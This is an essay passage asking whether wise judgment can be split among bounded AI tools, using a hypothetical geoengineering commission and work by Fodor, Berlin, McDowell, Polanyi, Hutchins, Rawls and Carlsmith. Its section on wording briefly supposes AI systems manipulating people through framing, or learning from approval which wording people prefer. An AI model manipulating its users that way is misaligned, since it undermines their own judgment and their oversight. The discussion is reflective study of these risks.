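No single philosopher defends this whole argument. Jerry Fodor wrote about how minds settle on beliefs, Isaiah Berlin about statesmen, John McDowell about moral character, and Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus about skill. Of the five, only Dreyfus made AI his main target, and the AI he criticised worked very differently from today's.

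### Any fact may matter

In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor distinguished the mind's modules from the processes of thought. A module, such as the visual system, does one kind of job and uses only its own store of information. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system doesn't use the measurement. A module is much like a tool that works from a fixed file.

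Fodor argued that settling on a belief is different, and he took science as his model. Evidence for or against a scientific claim can come from any part of what people know. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have been shining long enough for evolution to have happened as Darwin described. The objection disappeared for good only when physicists worked out that nuclear reactions power the Sun. Support for a claim also depends on the whole body of beliefs around it. When two theories fit the same measurements, scientists prefer the one that leaves the rest of their knowledge simpler, and they can't identify it by examining either theory alone.

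The commission could meet the same problem. Suppose an old treaty allows either of two countries to stop sharing a river if the other deliberately alters its flow. The programme would shift the rain that feeds the river, and one of the two countries has promised to pay for a third of the flights, so a quarrel over water could end the payments and ground the aircraft. The rainfall team doesn't read treaties, and the lawyers read only treaties about the atmosphere. Only someone who connected the treaty with both the rain and the money would see the risk.

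Fodor was gloomy about what this meant for psychology, and suggested that researchers had made almost no progress in understanding thought because thought is not modular. He did not claim that thinking is more than computation, though. He accepted that any computation reduces to combinations of a few basic operations, but pointed out that this doesn't show how anyone could learn to build a particular computation. He therefore accepted the existence claim, at least in its trivial form, and left the practicability claim open.

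Peter Carruthers argues in the opposite direction in *On Fodor's Problem*. If thinking is computation, it has to finish in a reasonable time, and he sees good reason to believe that only computations with modular parts can do so. Human thought must then consist of such parts. He proposes that people choose between explanations using abilities they already use to interpret what others say. The psychologist John Morton objected more simply in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that he could not find in himself the unified system of beliefs that Fodor took for granted.

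The two replies don't disprove the claim that any fact may matter, but they make it hard to believe that a good judge checks every fact. A commissioner recalls only a tiny part of what she knows. She may have forgotten a treaty she read ten years ago, so a tool that misses the treaty may be no worse than she is.

### Seeing which facts matter

In his 1957 BBC radio talk *Political Judgement*, Berlin asked what politically wise people know. He thought they rely very little on laws of politics. In the text published in 1996, he imagines a statesman in a crisis who has specialists collect similar cases from history and work out what they have in common. The specialists would find few cases, and the common features would be too general to help. A commission that asked its summariser for precedents might run into the same problem.

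Berlin thought successful statesmen can integrate "constantly changing, multicolored, evanescent, perpetually overlapping data" into one pattern. They see each fact as a sign of what may happen next and of what people can do about it. Emperor Joseph II of Austria was probably cleverer and better read than Bismarck, but Bismarck could sense how Germans, Frenchmen or Russians would react. Berlin also doubted that an observer who suggests a remedy for one social problem can predict scientifically how it will affect distant parts of society.

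Berlin thought people should study scientifically whatever they can isolate and inspect, and he called a reliable science of politics very far off, "even if it is not impossible in principle". His conclusion is therefore mostly about what people can do in practice. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, finds a deeper reason for it in Berlin's belief that human beings are free and their communities differ, so we cannot assume that politics has general laws as nature does.

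The weak point in Berlin's case is how he identifies good judgment. He picks out leaders largely by their success, and his examples of people who understood their material include Napoleon, whose invasion of Russia ruined him. He remarks that people of good judgment seem to have more luck than others, but anyone who chose the wise by their results would find the same. He does not count the leaders who trusted the same feeling and failed. The studies of experts and formulas give reason to distrust overall impressions, although they dealt with many similar cases and Berlin was writing about unique ones.

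McDowell (1979) makes a related claim about morality in *Virtue and Reason*. A kind person notices other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and a person who is only ever gentle will then act badly. So a truly kind person must also be sensitive to fairness and, by the same reasoning, to everything else that virtue requires. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex ability to see what a situation calls for, and that words such as "kind" and "fair" describe different uses of it. If he is right, the commission could not ask one tool what kindness requires and another what fairness requires, and then add up the answers.

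McDowell also argues, following Aristotle, that no set of rules can capture this ability. However carefully people write the rules, a case will turn up in which following them mechanically seems wrong. Nor can people rank their concerns in advance for every situation. Instead, one fact stands out, as when someone skips a party to comfort a friend because she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. Other facts may stop counting altogether. On McDowell's account, when a brave person stays in a dangerous situation, he sees the danger there as no reason to run at all, rather than as a reason outweighed by the reasons for staying.

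A sum with fixed weights can't represent this, because each measure keeps the same weight in every case. If one version of the programme were cheaper only because it left out compensation for ruined farmers, some commissioners would think the saving did not count in its favour at all.

McDowell thinks such perceptions are open to argument. A skilful description can bring someone to see a case differently, and teachers can pass on a moral outlook by giving a few examples and discussing why each was the right thing to do. He thinks this works because people share a nature and ways of living. A critic tool could write such descriptions, but a commissioner would still have to see their point.

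### Skills that people cannot spell out

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the fact that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. She relies on many small movements while she attends to the ride, and if she attended only to the movements, she could not ride. People recognise faces in a similar way. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when he saw photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about.

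Polanyi thought that learning the fragments of a skill is never enough, because the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. Medical students, for example, can memorise the symptoms of a disease and still need to learn at the bedside how to recognise it. But Polanyi also held that taking something apart deepens people's understanding of it, provided they then put it back together, which is the order the mediating assessments protocol follows.

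Dreyfus described how people outgrow rules. His example in a 1998 lecture was a new driver who changes gear when the speedometer reads 10. With practice, she listens for the strain of the engine, a cue that is harder to describe and allows exceptions. Later she must also decide which features of a situation matter. *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) describes experts as people who have moved beyond rules to respond intuitively. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus thought that problem-solving depends partly on "fringe consciousness", a dim awareness that some ill-defined factor is relevant, and that computers could not reproduce it.

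Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI built from rules that programmers wrote, an approach he and his brother Stuart called "atomistic". They welcomed the revival of neural networks because a network could acquire a skill without anyone supplying a theory of the subject. Modern language models are neural networks, so even if nobody can write down a rule for a job, that does not show that a tool can't do it. For example, someone who can't say how people recognise faces can still ask a tool whether two photographs show the same man, and check the answer against his known identity.

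Skills of this kind cause more trouble when a worker has to pass on what it has learned. A tool that reads an archive may notice patterns that its two-page reply leaves out, just as an experienced diplomat's report may leave out much of what he sensed in a meeting.

| Author | What is hard to split | What the author allows | Effect on the case against bounded tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Testing a belief against everything else one believes | Any computation reduces to simple steps | Useful parts may be very hard to find |
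| Berlin | Reading a unique political situation | Science should do whatever it can | Tools can inform a judge but not replace one |
| McDowell | Seeing which fact matters morally | People can persuade and teach one another | Separate answers about separate virtues will not add up |
| Polanyi | Coordinating the parts of a skill | Analysis helps if people put the parts together again | Splitting can help if somebody with the skill recombines |
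| Dreyfus | Expert response to a situation | Neural networks can learn skills without written rules | Weak against tools that learn from examples |

### Whether a tool needs its material in advance

The argument fails as it stands because a bounded task does not have to receive its material in advance. A tool can search for documents, request more information from the commission or read a very long file at once, and still count as bounded.

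The last step has a separate fault. Even if every task leaves something out, there may be nothing that all the tasks leave out. The commission could keep sending requests until the tools had, between them, read every document it owned. They would still miss connections between documents that no single tool had read together.

Suppose the commission has 10,000 facts, and a tool can compare 100 of them at a time. The facts form 49,995,000 pairs, and one request covers 4,950 pairs, so checking every pair for a connection takes at least 10,100 requests.

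| Facts that must come together | Requests needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Two | 10,100 |
| Three | 1.03 million |
| Four | 106 million |

The treaty, the rain and the promised payments make a group of three, so searching for them would take about a million requests. That is possible, since Meyerson and colleagues solved a Hanoi puzzle with about that many moves, but each additional fact in the group multiplies the work by about a hundred. A tool that can read all 10,000 facts at once needs only one request, though it might still miss the connection.

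A defender of the argument can repair it by basing it on the purpose a tool is given instead of the material. A search tool still has to be told what to look for. "Find anything that could end the programme early" is a specified task, because the commissioners can check whether each result, including the river treaty, qualifies. A request to "find anything that matters to our decision" is too open to be a specified task, because they would have to make the decision to know whether the answer was complete. A more open request covers more of what might matter but gives people less to check the answer against.

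The repaired version seems right, but it shows only that somebody has to supply the purposes, not that one mind has to hold all the material. The commissioners can supply the purposes together, in several rounds, as surprising results prompt new requests.

### Groups that know more than their members

No one person sees everything about a large matter, yet people have judged some large matters well, so good judgment can't require such a person. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins showed how a group can manage without one in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, a study of navigation on a United States Navy ship. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the bridge sighted landmarks and reported their directions by telephone. Another sailor wrote the directions down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's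 position.

Once, when the main compass failed, the team had to correct every direction by hand. After dozens of clumsy attempts, the sailors settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic, which none of them had planned as a whole. So a group can sometimes find a good way to divide a problem by working on it together, even if no member could have written down that division at the start.

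The navigators had advantages that a tree of isolated workers lacks. The chart showed all the directions together, so they could see at a glance whether the lines met. Their knowledge also overlapped, because senior sailors had usually done the junior jobs and could spot mistakes in them. And the navigators didn't have to decide where the ship should go, because someone else had already done that.

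Dividing the work can even be better than having everyone act on the best overall view. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point about science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a cure by two methods, whose chances of success are independent. If n laboratories use the better method, it has a 60 × (1 − 0.5^n) per cent chance of success. The worse method has a 30 × (1 − 0.5^n) per cent chance if n laboratories use it. If every laboratory picks the more promising method, the chance of a cure is about 60 per cent. If three of them try the other method, the chance rises to about 70 per cent. Kitcher suggested that scientists who want credit may spread out for selfish reasons, since a less crowded method offers each a better chance of being first.

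Science is also the model for Fodor's account of belief. Kelvin, Darwin and the physicists who explained the Sun were different people, but evidence from one field still reached the other. But this took decades, and scientists could recognise the answer when it came. The commission has less time and will not get that kind of confirmation.

### Who puts the climate evidence together

The closest real-life counterpart to the commission is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It divides the evidence among three working groups, one on the physical science, one on the effects on people and nature and how to adapt to them, and one on ways to limit emissions. Nearly 800 authors wrote the three groups' reports for its sixth assessment, which ended in 2023.

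The groups could work largely apart because they agreed on a few things beforehand, such as a common set of probability terms in which "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. The group on emissions got its estimates of the warming in each possible future from simple climate models tuned to the physical scientists' findings. This arrangement fits Simon's account, since parts that are strongly connected internally exchange only a few numbers with each other.

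Reflecting sunlight did not fit this division, because different groups covered its effects on the climate, its risks to people and how to govern it. Authors from all three groups therefore worked on a joint text about it.

A few dozen people, most of whom had written parts of the earlier reports, then wrote the synthesis report. Probably none of them had read all the thousands of pages behind it, but each knew one part well and had long meetings with people who knew the others. Government delegates then went through the summary line by line. So the integration was the work of a small group with overlapping knowledge and plenty of time to talk, rather than of one person or a rule.

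The IPCC's reports are also supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to the synthesis report, reflecting sunlight would bring many new risks that people do not yet understand well. Governments have to decide whether those risks are worth taking. The IPCC is therefore good evidence that an institution can assemble the facts for a judgment like the commission's, but it provides no evidence that an institution can divide up the work of weighing them.

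### How much has to meet in one head

In the discussion of Wentworth's post against dividing up thought, an engineer said that, in his experience, ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could, and that they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others know. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely, because no simplified description of a part holds in every situation, and nobody would understand the project well enough to notice when one was wrong.

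He often ended up working on the algorithms, the laser, the chips and the users' requirements himself, although he was not the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm, and only someone who understood both would think of it. Similarly, the best response in the river treaty case might be a new agreement between the two countries, which no rainfall expert would propose, or a different flight schedule, which no lawyer would propose.

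This is one person's experience, but it fits the cases of the navigators and the IPCC, where people also shared much of what they knew. It supports having a few people who each understand several parts, but it does not show that one person must understand them all.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that some AI alignment research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more researchers cannot replace years of thought. Sequential work can still be divided, as in the Hanoi puzzle, where a short message gave each call all the information it needed. But a researcher's fifth year of thought depends on the earlier four in a way that notes may not capture, because, as Polanyi argued, people know things they cannot put into words. Soares was also describing a young field without agreed methods, where it is hard to tell whether the problem is sequential or researchers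 just lack a good way to divide it.

So the four-step argument does not show that breaking up a judgment is impossible in principle. Fodor and Berlin both leave open a decomposition that nobody has found yet, and no human judge takes in the whole either. The argument still supports a weaker claim about how hard decomposition is and how often that matters. The difficulty depends on how many facts have to be considered together and how much of what each worker learns will fit in a message. The evidence on frequency is thin. Ought's film reviews, Wu and colleagues' book summaries and the engineer's devices all include cases where connections between the parts mattered, but none of them shows how often a large public decision depends on such a connection. If this is rare, the commission could accept the risk and rely on separate reports, but if it is common, the commission should pay a few people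 to follow every part of the inquiry and give them tools that can read across all of it.

On McDowell's account, which fact matters depends on what the person judging cares about, so making it easier to read more material would not answer him. A request to a tool contains only the concerns that somebody thought to write down. Several people can bring such concerns to a decision as well as one person can, but they will not all bring the same ones.

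## New concepts and conflicting values

The commissioners will express some of their concerns in words made for simpler cases, such as "victim". Suppose the particle programme raises a valley's chance of a severe flood from 10 to 15 per cent a year. Over a century, the valley would have about fifteen severe floods instead of ten. If a flood comes in year eight, nobody can tell whether it is one of the five extra ones, so it is unclear whether a family that lost its house is a victim of the programme.

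A tool can estimate the two percentages, but they don't determine whom to compensate or how much to pay. The commission could pay every flooded family a third of its losses, because a third of the floods are due to the programme. It could pay nobody, because no family can show that the programme caused its flood. Or it could pay everyone in the valley, flooded or not, for living with a higher risk. All three readings give the same result in ordinary cases, such as when a driver knocks down a wall. The commission has to pick one before a tool can estimate the number of victims or the cost of compensation.

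### Principles and cases that revise each other

Moral philosophers usually approach such questions by a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant argument and theory. People begin with their considered judgments, the moral views they hold when they know enough about the matter, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. Then they look for principles that would explain those judgments and extend them to new cases.

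Suppose Amina, one of the commissioners, starts from the principle that whoever causes a loss must pay for it. She is confident that the flooded family deserves something, but under her principle it gets nothing, because nobody can show what caused the flood. So she changes the principle to require whoever raises the risk of a loss to pay a matching share when the loss happens.

The principle Amina adopted because of the flood also applies to countries whose emissions have warmed the planet, since warming can raise the risk of floods too. She had thought that only the governments behind the programme should pay, because they alone set out to change the weather. The new principle leads her to give up that judgment.

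She could have kept her view of the emitters and limited the principle to deliberate acts. Both positions are consistent, and neither logic nor the climate data favours one over the other.

Rawls distinguished a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, in which people only make the views they started with more consistent, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields. He preferred the wide version but doubted that anyone could complete it. He also accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on where she started and how her reflection went.

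Critics such as the philosopher Richard Brandt object that a set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, replies that when two people reach different equilibria, they can go back to the point where they began to disagree and ask which of them made the better choice. A tool could help the commission with part of this by recording every revision and the reason for it, which would show Amina and Boris where they began to differ.

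### Which moves a tool could make

| Move | A request the commission might write | Can it be a bounded request? |
|---|---|---|
| Find conflicts | Which of these twelve judgments contradict this principle? | Yes, and people can check each one |
| Propose principles | Draft five principles that fit all twelve judgments | Yes for the fit; doubtful for whether a principle explains the judgments or only lists them |
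| Invent test cases | Describe a situation in which this principle gives a result I would reject | Yes, since she can see at once whether she rejects it |
| Bring in other theories | What does psychology show about how people judge deliberate harm? | Yes once somebody has named the field |
| Choose what to revise | Should I give up the principle or my view of the emitters? | Doubtful: the answer is part of the judgment |
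| Stop | Am I finished? | Doubtful |

The last move is hard to assign because the equilibrium is a state of Amina's own beliefs, and in this method a principle counts only once it persuades her. A tool could follow a rule, such as stopping when twenty new test cases in a row have changed nothing. Anyone could check whether the tool obeyed the rule, but the result would depend on how well the cases were chosen, and the next case might still upset the equilibrium. A tool could also predict what Amina would accept after another month of thought, much as the Habermas Machine predicts how people will rank a statement, but the commission could check that prediction only if she did the thinking.

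Whoever chooses the order of the cases also has some power over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The commission could give half its members the cases in one order and half in another. If the two halves judged differently, that would show that the order mattered, but not which half had judged better.

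### Extending concepts as people would

The question about flood victims concerns how a concept applies outside its familiar uses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers helping people decide such questions a main use of philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at the AI company Anthropic, he compares a concept's familiar uses to the data on which developers train a model. Advanced AI systems will meet many cases outside those uses, so it matters how they extend words such as "honest" and "harmless".

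Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend concepts and moral practices to new questions. For example, people who ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments can extend their existing moral practices in more than one direction. They may still care that the answer comes from their own way of refining their values, even if they cannot describe it. He therefore calls the aim "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy, and suggests that teaching it to an AI system may be more like bringing somebody up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. He accepts that different people would extend the same concept differently, and leaves open whose way a system should follow.

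Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced systems will be able to reason in this way. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so when they could reason in some other way. If a commission asks a tool "Is this family a victim?", the tool decides how the word applies. The commission can reduce the worry by asking instead for three ways of applying "victim" to the case, with the drawbacks of each. The commissioners then make the choice, unless the tool omits the reading they would have preferred.

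### When the wording decides the answer

An AI system that is unsure how to extend a concept can often ask people. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it sometimes can't: the situation may be too complicated for them to understand, there may be no time, or the way the system explains the situation may determine their answer.

His main example of all three is manipulation. People roughly understand the difference between persuasion and manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. A system that predicted people's reactions far better than any advertiser or parent could would constantly face unclear cases. It might predict that people would say yes to one wording of a question and no to another, so it could not ask what they think without choosing their answer.

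Psychologists have long known that wording affects people's choices. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose the certain option, but only 22 per cent chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

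A summariser that reports deaths from heat has to use one or both of these descriptions. The choice matters even if the commission's present tools cannot predict how each commissioner will react. A system trained on readers' approval could learn which wording they prefer without anyone intending it. The simplest protection is to ask for the main findings in both forms and take a trial vote after each. If the result changes, the commissioners know that the wording decided it, though they still have to work out what they think.

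Carlsmith limits his argument in several ways. He thinks people only need to build systems that follow instructions and do not go out of control, not an AI they could trust to run the world forever. People can recognise the most obvious dangers, such as an AI killing people or lying about its motives, without subtle philosophy. Borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life, for example, need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. People also often get philosophical questions wrong and recover.

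He therefore suggests first building AI systems for jobs that don't need very human-like philosophy, then using those systems to help with the harder questions. He worries that manipulation is an exception, because the systems doing the earlier jobs may already be able to manipulate the people they work with.

He considers a philosophical mistake most serious when it puts people permanently on the wrong path. The commission can sort its own questions by how hard a mistake would be to correct. If it adopts a poor definition of "victim", a later commission can pay the families it left out. A mistake about whether people alive now are entitled to commit later generations to the flights would be much harder to undo once the programme had been running for decades.

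### Whether anyone can say what good philosophy is

Carlsmith also suspects that philosophy, and especially ethics, is harder to check than other work that lacks quick tests. No later outcome shows whether an answer is right, as with the questions of value that the commission might put to its forecaster. People can see which views gain agreement over time, but that doesn't show which views are right.

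Wei Dai, who argued with Wentworth about copies of one person, has long worried about what lies behind this difficulty. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes moving from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability and decision theory, each time asking what the last subject rested on. He ended at metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. After roughly ten years he was making little progress alone, and almost nobody else seemed interested. He summarises the views of four people in AI safety. One hoped to leave philosophical questions to digital copies of human minds, and another was sure of an idea but too busy to publish it. The third kept the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but worked on something else.

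Dai worries that nobody has an account of good philosophical reasoning to build into AI systems. Thane Ruthenis, the runner-up in AI Impacts' essay competition, argues in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that people who don't know how philosophical work divides into parts cannot hand the parts out competently, train AI systems to do them or measure success.

That is a little too strong, because people often judge work well without a theory of what makes it good. The competition attracted 90 entries, and its judges agreed more about which four were best than about their order. But a panel's agreement is a weaker check than an answer key. A commission that relied on it would need judges who could tell whether an argument was sound or only fluent.

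*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes a more hopeful view. According to the paper, the philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science much like the others, though a non-natural one like mathematics and computer science. If he is right, AI systems might improve at philosophy as they improve at mathematics. But the comparison is limited, because even if every step of an argument about flood victims can be checked like a mathematical proof, another commissioner may reject its premises.

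One reader of Dai's post, who was building a company, doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. He thought people reason badly through long chains of abstract argument unless they get regular feedback from reality, and said he had learned more about his own values by acting than by reading. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would answer, but granted that there may be no correct method. Another reader pointed out that if there is none, people have more reason to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate to systems smarter than they are. That seems right, and it connects to Carlsmith's pigs example, where people care about the method because it is theirs.

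### Philosophy as the search for parts

Ruthenis tries to supply the missing account by defining philosophical reasoning as finding assumptions under which people can split part of the world into areas and study each separately. Physics and economics both grew out of philosophy in this way, and a physicist no longer needs to know any economics.

He borrows a test for good concepts from John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the parts of a system, and let H be a short description of the whole. H is a good description if, for every part,

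P(Lᵢ | H, all the other parts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

Someone who knows H learns almost nothing more about one part by looking at the others. For a spinning gear, H would include its material and speed, leaving mostly small flaws peculiar to each fragment. Similarly, in Simon's building, the average temperature of the next room replaces a reading from every cubicle in it. Ruthenis's example of a failure is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. To fit the measurements, it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

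If Ruthenis's definition is right, finding the split is the philosophical work, and tools can start answering the resulting questions only after it is done. In the flood case, whether the work can be split depends on the concept chosen. If a family's payment is its loss multiplied by the programme's share of the risk, climate scientists can estimate the share and surveyors can value the houses without consulting each other. But if each family must show that the programme caused its own flood, the work can't be split.

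But the concept that best divides the work may not be the fairest one. Some commissioners may think that people whose homes are destroyed deserve full compensation, whatever the odds were. Ruthenis sees a version of this problem. He treats moral philosophy as generalising from people's moral feelings, but concedes that deciding which feelings to count, for example by leaving out those of violent criminals, introduces an "ought".

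He illustrates his account of wisdom, as rules that predict how well one's other rules will work, with a reader who is awake at one in the morning before an early appointment. Fifteen more minutes of reading seem harmless, but the same reasoning kept her up until 6.40 last week, so the wise choice is to distrust it and go to sleep. A commission that extends a "temporary" programme by ten years at a time may be in her position. A tool could count how often governments ended similar programmes on time, but somebody would first have to decide which programmes were similar.

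The judges liked the essay's ambition more than its argument. Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on long-term risks from AI, found that it stated many claims without defending them. Bradford Saad thought its definition of philosophy covered at most a narrow part of the field. David Manley's objection matters most for AI tools. He argues that physicists who debate whether strings are fundamental are also choosing concepts, yet they are doing physics. He thinks the question becomes philosophical when no evidence could settle it even in principle. If he is right, Ruthenis has described how people find useful parts but not why philosophy is so hard to check.

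Ruthenis also claimed that language models store a vast number of ready-made concepts and cannot derive new ones. He was writing about the models of 2024 and reported no test of the claim.

### What the competition was for

The organisers of the 2024 competition feared that AI would learn to automate clever actions sooner than wise ones, and asked what automating wisdom and philosophy would take. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a judge who had presented Ought's early work on factored cognition, wanted entries with sound reasoning, improvements to the relevant concepts, and a connection to experiments or working systems. He thought the essays averaged about one to one and a half of these three features.

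Several prize-winning proposals would leave the thinking to people. Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed advisers for governments that would answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. Their systems would begin by summarising experts' views, later reframe discussions, and might eventually account for most of the expert discussion. Officials would at first get help in choosing a question, but it may eventually be hard to tell whether they or the systems chose it.

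According to AI Impacts, Saad wanted more datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning, including small demonstrations of mistakes that could become catastrophic in stronger systems. Such tests suit some parts of the work well. For example, researchers can plant a contradiction in an argument and count how often a model finds it, or reword a moral question and see whether the model's answer changes. But the commission couldn't use either score to judge whether the model had the right concept of a victim.

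Manley distinguished improving human thinking from giving AI systems wisdom of their own. A system can improve human thinking without being wise, and he was more hopeful about this approach as a way to make AI safe. He added that if an AI reasons in steps that people can inspect, its work also improves their thinking.

### Values without a common scale

Once the commissioners agree on whom the programme harms, they must weigh those harms against its benefits. Suppose the forecasts for four plans are as follows (the figures are invented).

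| Plan | Heat deaths prevented | Families who lose their land |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 |
| Half strength | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Half strength, with new irrigation | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Full strength | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The commissioners can't say exactly how many lost farms are as bad as one death, but they agree the number is between 5 and 50. That is enough to settle some comparisons. The half-strength plan loses four farms for each death it prevents, so it is better than no programme anywhere in that range. Adding irrigation makes the plan better still.

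The full-strength plan prevents 40,000 more deaths than the half-strength plan but loses 760,000 more farms, or 19 for each extra death prevented. That is inside the range, so neither plan is better. They are not equally good either, because then any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Irrigation improves the half-strength plan, but the full-strength plan then loses 20 more farms for each extra death it prevents, which is still inside the range. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of values that cannot be compared. Ruth Chang argues that such options can be compared, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

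Others would say that an exact rate exists but the commissioners don't know it. That makes little practical difference. A bounded tool can still discard the two plans that lose at every rate and report that the rest of the choice depends on whether one death is worse than 20 lost farms. This helps the commissioners because they can then discuss that one question instead of arguing about all four plans.

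It also hides a disagreement. Clara may believe that no government may take away the rain of people who have refused the programme, whatever the number of deaths. She has no rate to offer, so a range from 5 to 50 excludes her view, and the tool will discard the plan she prefers. McDowell would recognise her position, in which one fact stops the others from counting. The commission can address this disagreement by asking its members whether they accept any rate before it asks them for one.

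### Weighing harms known through summaries

Someone who hopes bounded tools will be enough can accept all this and propose that people keep these parts while the tools do the reading, forecasting and arithmetic. That division of work depends on the commissioners understanding what they are weighing.

Amina has to say whether one death is worse than 20 families losing their land. All she knows about those families may be a line in a summary, "200,000 households would lose their holdings", which leaves out whether they could find other work, whether their children would leave school and whether their villages would survive. Her view would hardly count as a considered judgment by Rawls's conditions, because she doesn't know enough. Commissioners from governments that hope to gain from the cooling would fail another of his conditions.

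Ministers have always decided such things from memoranda, and nobody could know 200,000 losses at first hand. Tools may help by translating testimony that no official would otherwise have read. But if one model drafts every summary, the same omission can appear in all of them, and a commissioner can't ask about a kind of harm she has never heard of.

Part of the remedy is to let people who face the harm speak directly to the commissioners. For a study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin proposes asking the public for judgments about particular cases, since few people hold worked-out moral theories. This takes modest time for a decision of such length. If the programme threatened farming in 120 districts, hearing an hour of testimony from each would take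 a commissioner three 40-hour weeks.

The commission could also check whether its members are weighing the harms themselves by having each write down, before the vote, which fact would reverse her decision if it turned out to be false. A commissioner who can name such a fact, for example the number of farms that irrigation would save, has probably thought about how the harms compare. If she can only repeat the draft's conclusion, she has left the weighing to the person or AI tool that wrote it.

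None of this reaches the people who would live under the particles in 2090. A tool can write a speech that a farmer of that year might make, and the commissioners may find it moving, but they can't check it against what a real farmer of 2090 would say. The people who still have to weigh the harms to that generation therefore know only what the tools have told them about those harms.

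## Whether wisdom needs autonomy or superhuman generality

Commissioners who know the people of 2090 only through their tools may wish for a better adviser, one that decides for itself what to investigate, understands treaties as well as rainfall, and sees further than they do. These are three separate properties, though people often discuss them as one. Autonomy is a system's freedom to choose its own steps and inquiries over time, without waiting for requests. Generality is one system's competence across many domains. Superhuman ability means doing something better than the best human experts.

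Existing machines show that autonomy, generality and superhuman ability can each exist without the other two. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own route and recharges itself, but it does only one job, and no better than a person. An early chat model could discuss contracts, cooking and chemistry, but a specialist knew more about each, and the model did nothing until somebody typed. A chess program beats every grandmaster, but it only plays chess and does nothing until it is given a position. The commission can therefore ask which of the three properties wise advice requires, and whether the adviser must have them or people can supply them.

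### What to find out next

The best argument for autonomy is that an adviser limited to answering requests may never find out that people asked the wrong thing. Johnson and colleagues count the search for missing information as part of wisdom.

Suppose refusing the particle programme is worth 0, and authorising it is worth 100 if the South Asian monsoon holds up and −200 if the monsoon weakens badly, which has a 30 per cent chance. Authorising is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average, so a commission that had to decide today would authorise. If it could first find out whether the monsoon would hold up, it would authorise only in that case, and would average 0.7 × 100 = 70. Finding out first is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60.

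Suppose a real trial is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. The commission would go ahead only after a reassuring result. The trial would be correctly reassuring in 56 per cent of all cases and wrongly reassuring in 6 per cent. The average payoff is then 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 44, which is 34 more than without a trial.

| What the commission could find out | What it would do with the answer | Worth |
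|---|---|---|
| Whether the monsoon will weaken, for certain | Refuse if it will | 60 |
| The same, from a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time | Refuse if the trial shows weakening | 34 |
| Whether fuel will be dear or cheap, at even odds, which changes the value of authorising by 5 either way | Authorise in both cases | 0 |

The price of fuel is more uncertain than the monsoon, but finding it out is worth nothing because it would not change the decision. A tool can do this arithmetic, but the figures of 100 and −200 are value judgments. If the commissioners thought a failed monsoon was only half as bad, knowing about it in advance would be worth 30 instead of 60. The tool also cannot put a value on a question that nobody has listed, such as whether a treaty allows a country to stop sharing a river.

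Each answer also changes which question is worth asking next. If the trial shows that rain weakens, the commission will want to know whether a smaller programme would avoid this. If not, it may ask whether the governments funding the programme will continue to do so. Following a fixed list of questions wastes effort, sometimes a great deal. Suppose the monsoon weakens sharply above some yearly quantity of particles, and the commission wants to find that quantity to the nearest thousand tonnes in a range of 1,024,000 tonnes. A fixed plan needs about a thousand runs of a climate model. A program that uses each result to choose the next run can start in the middle and discard half the range every time, so it needs only ten runs if each gives a clear answer.

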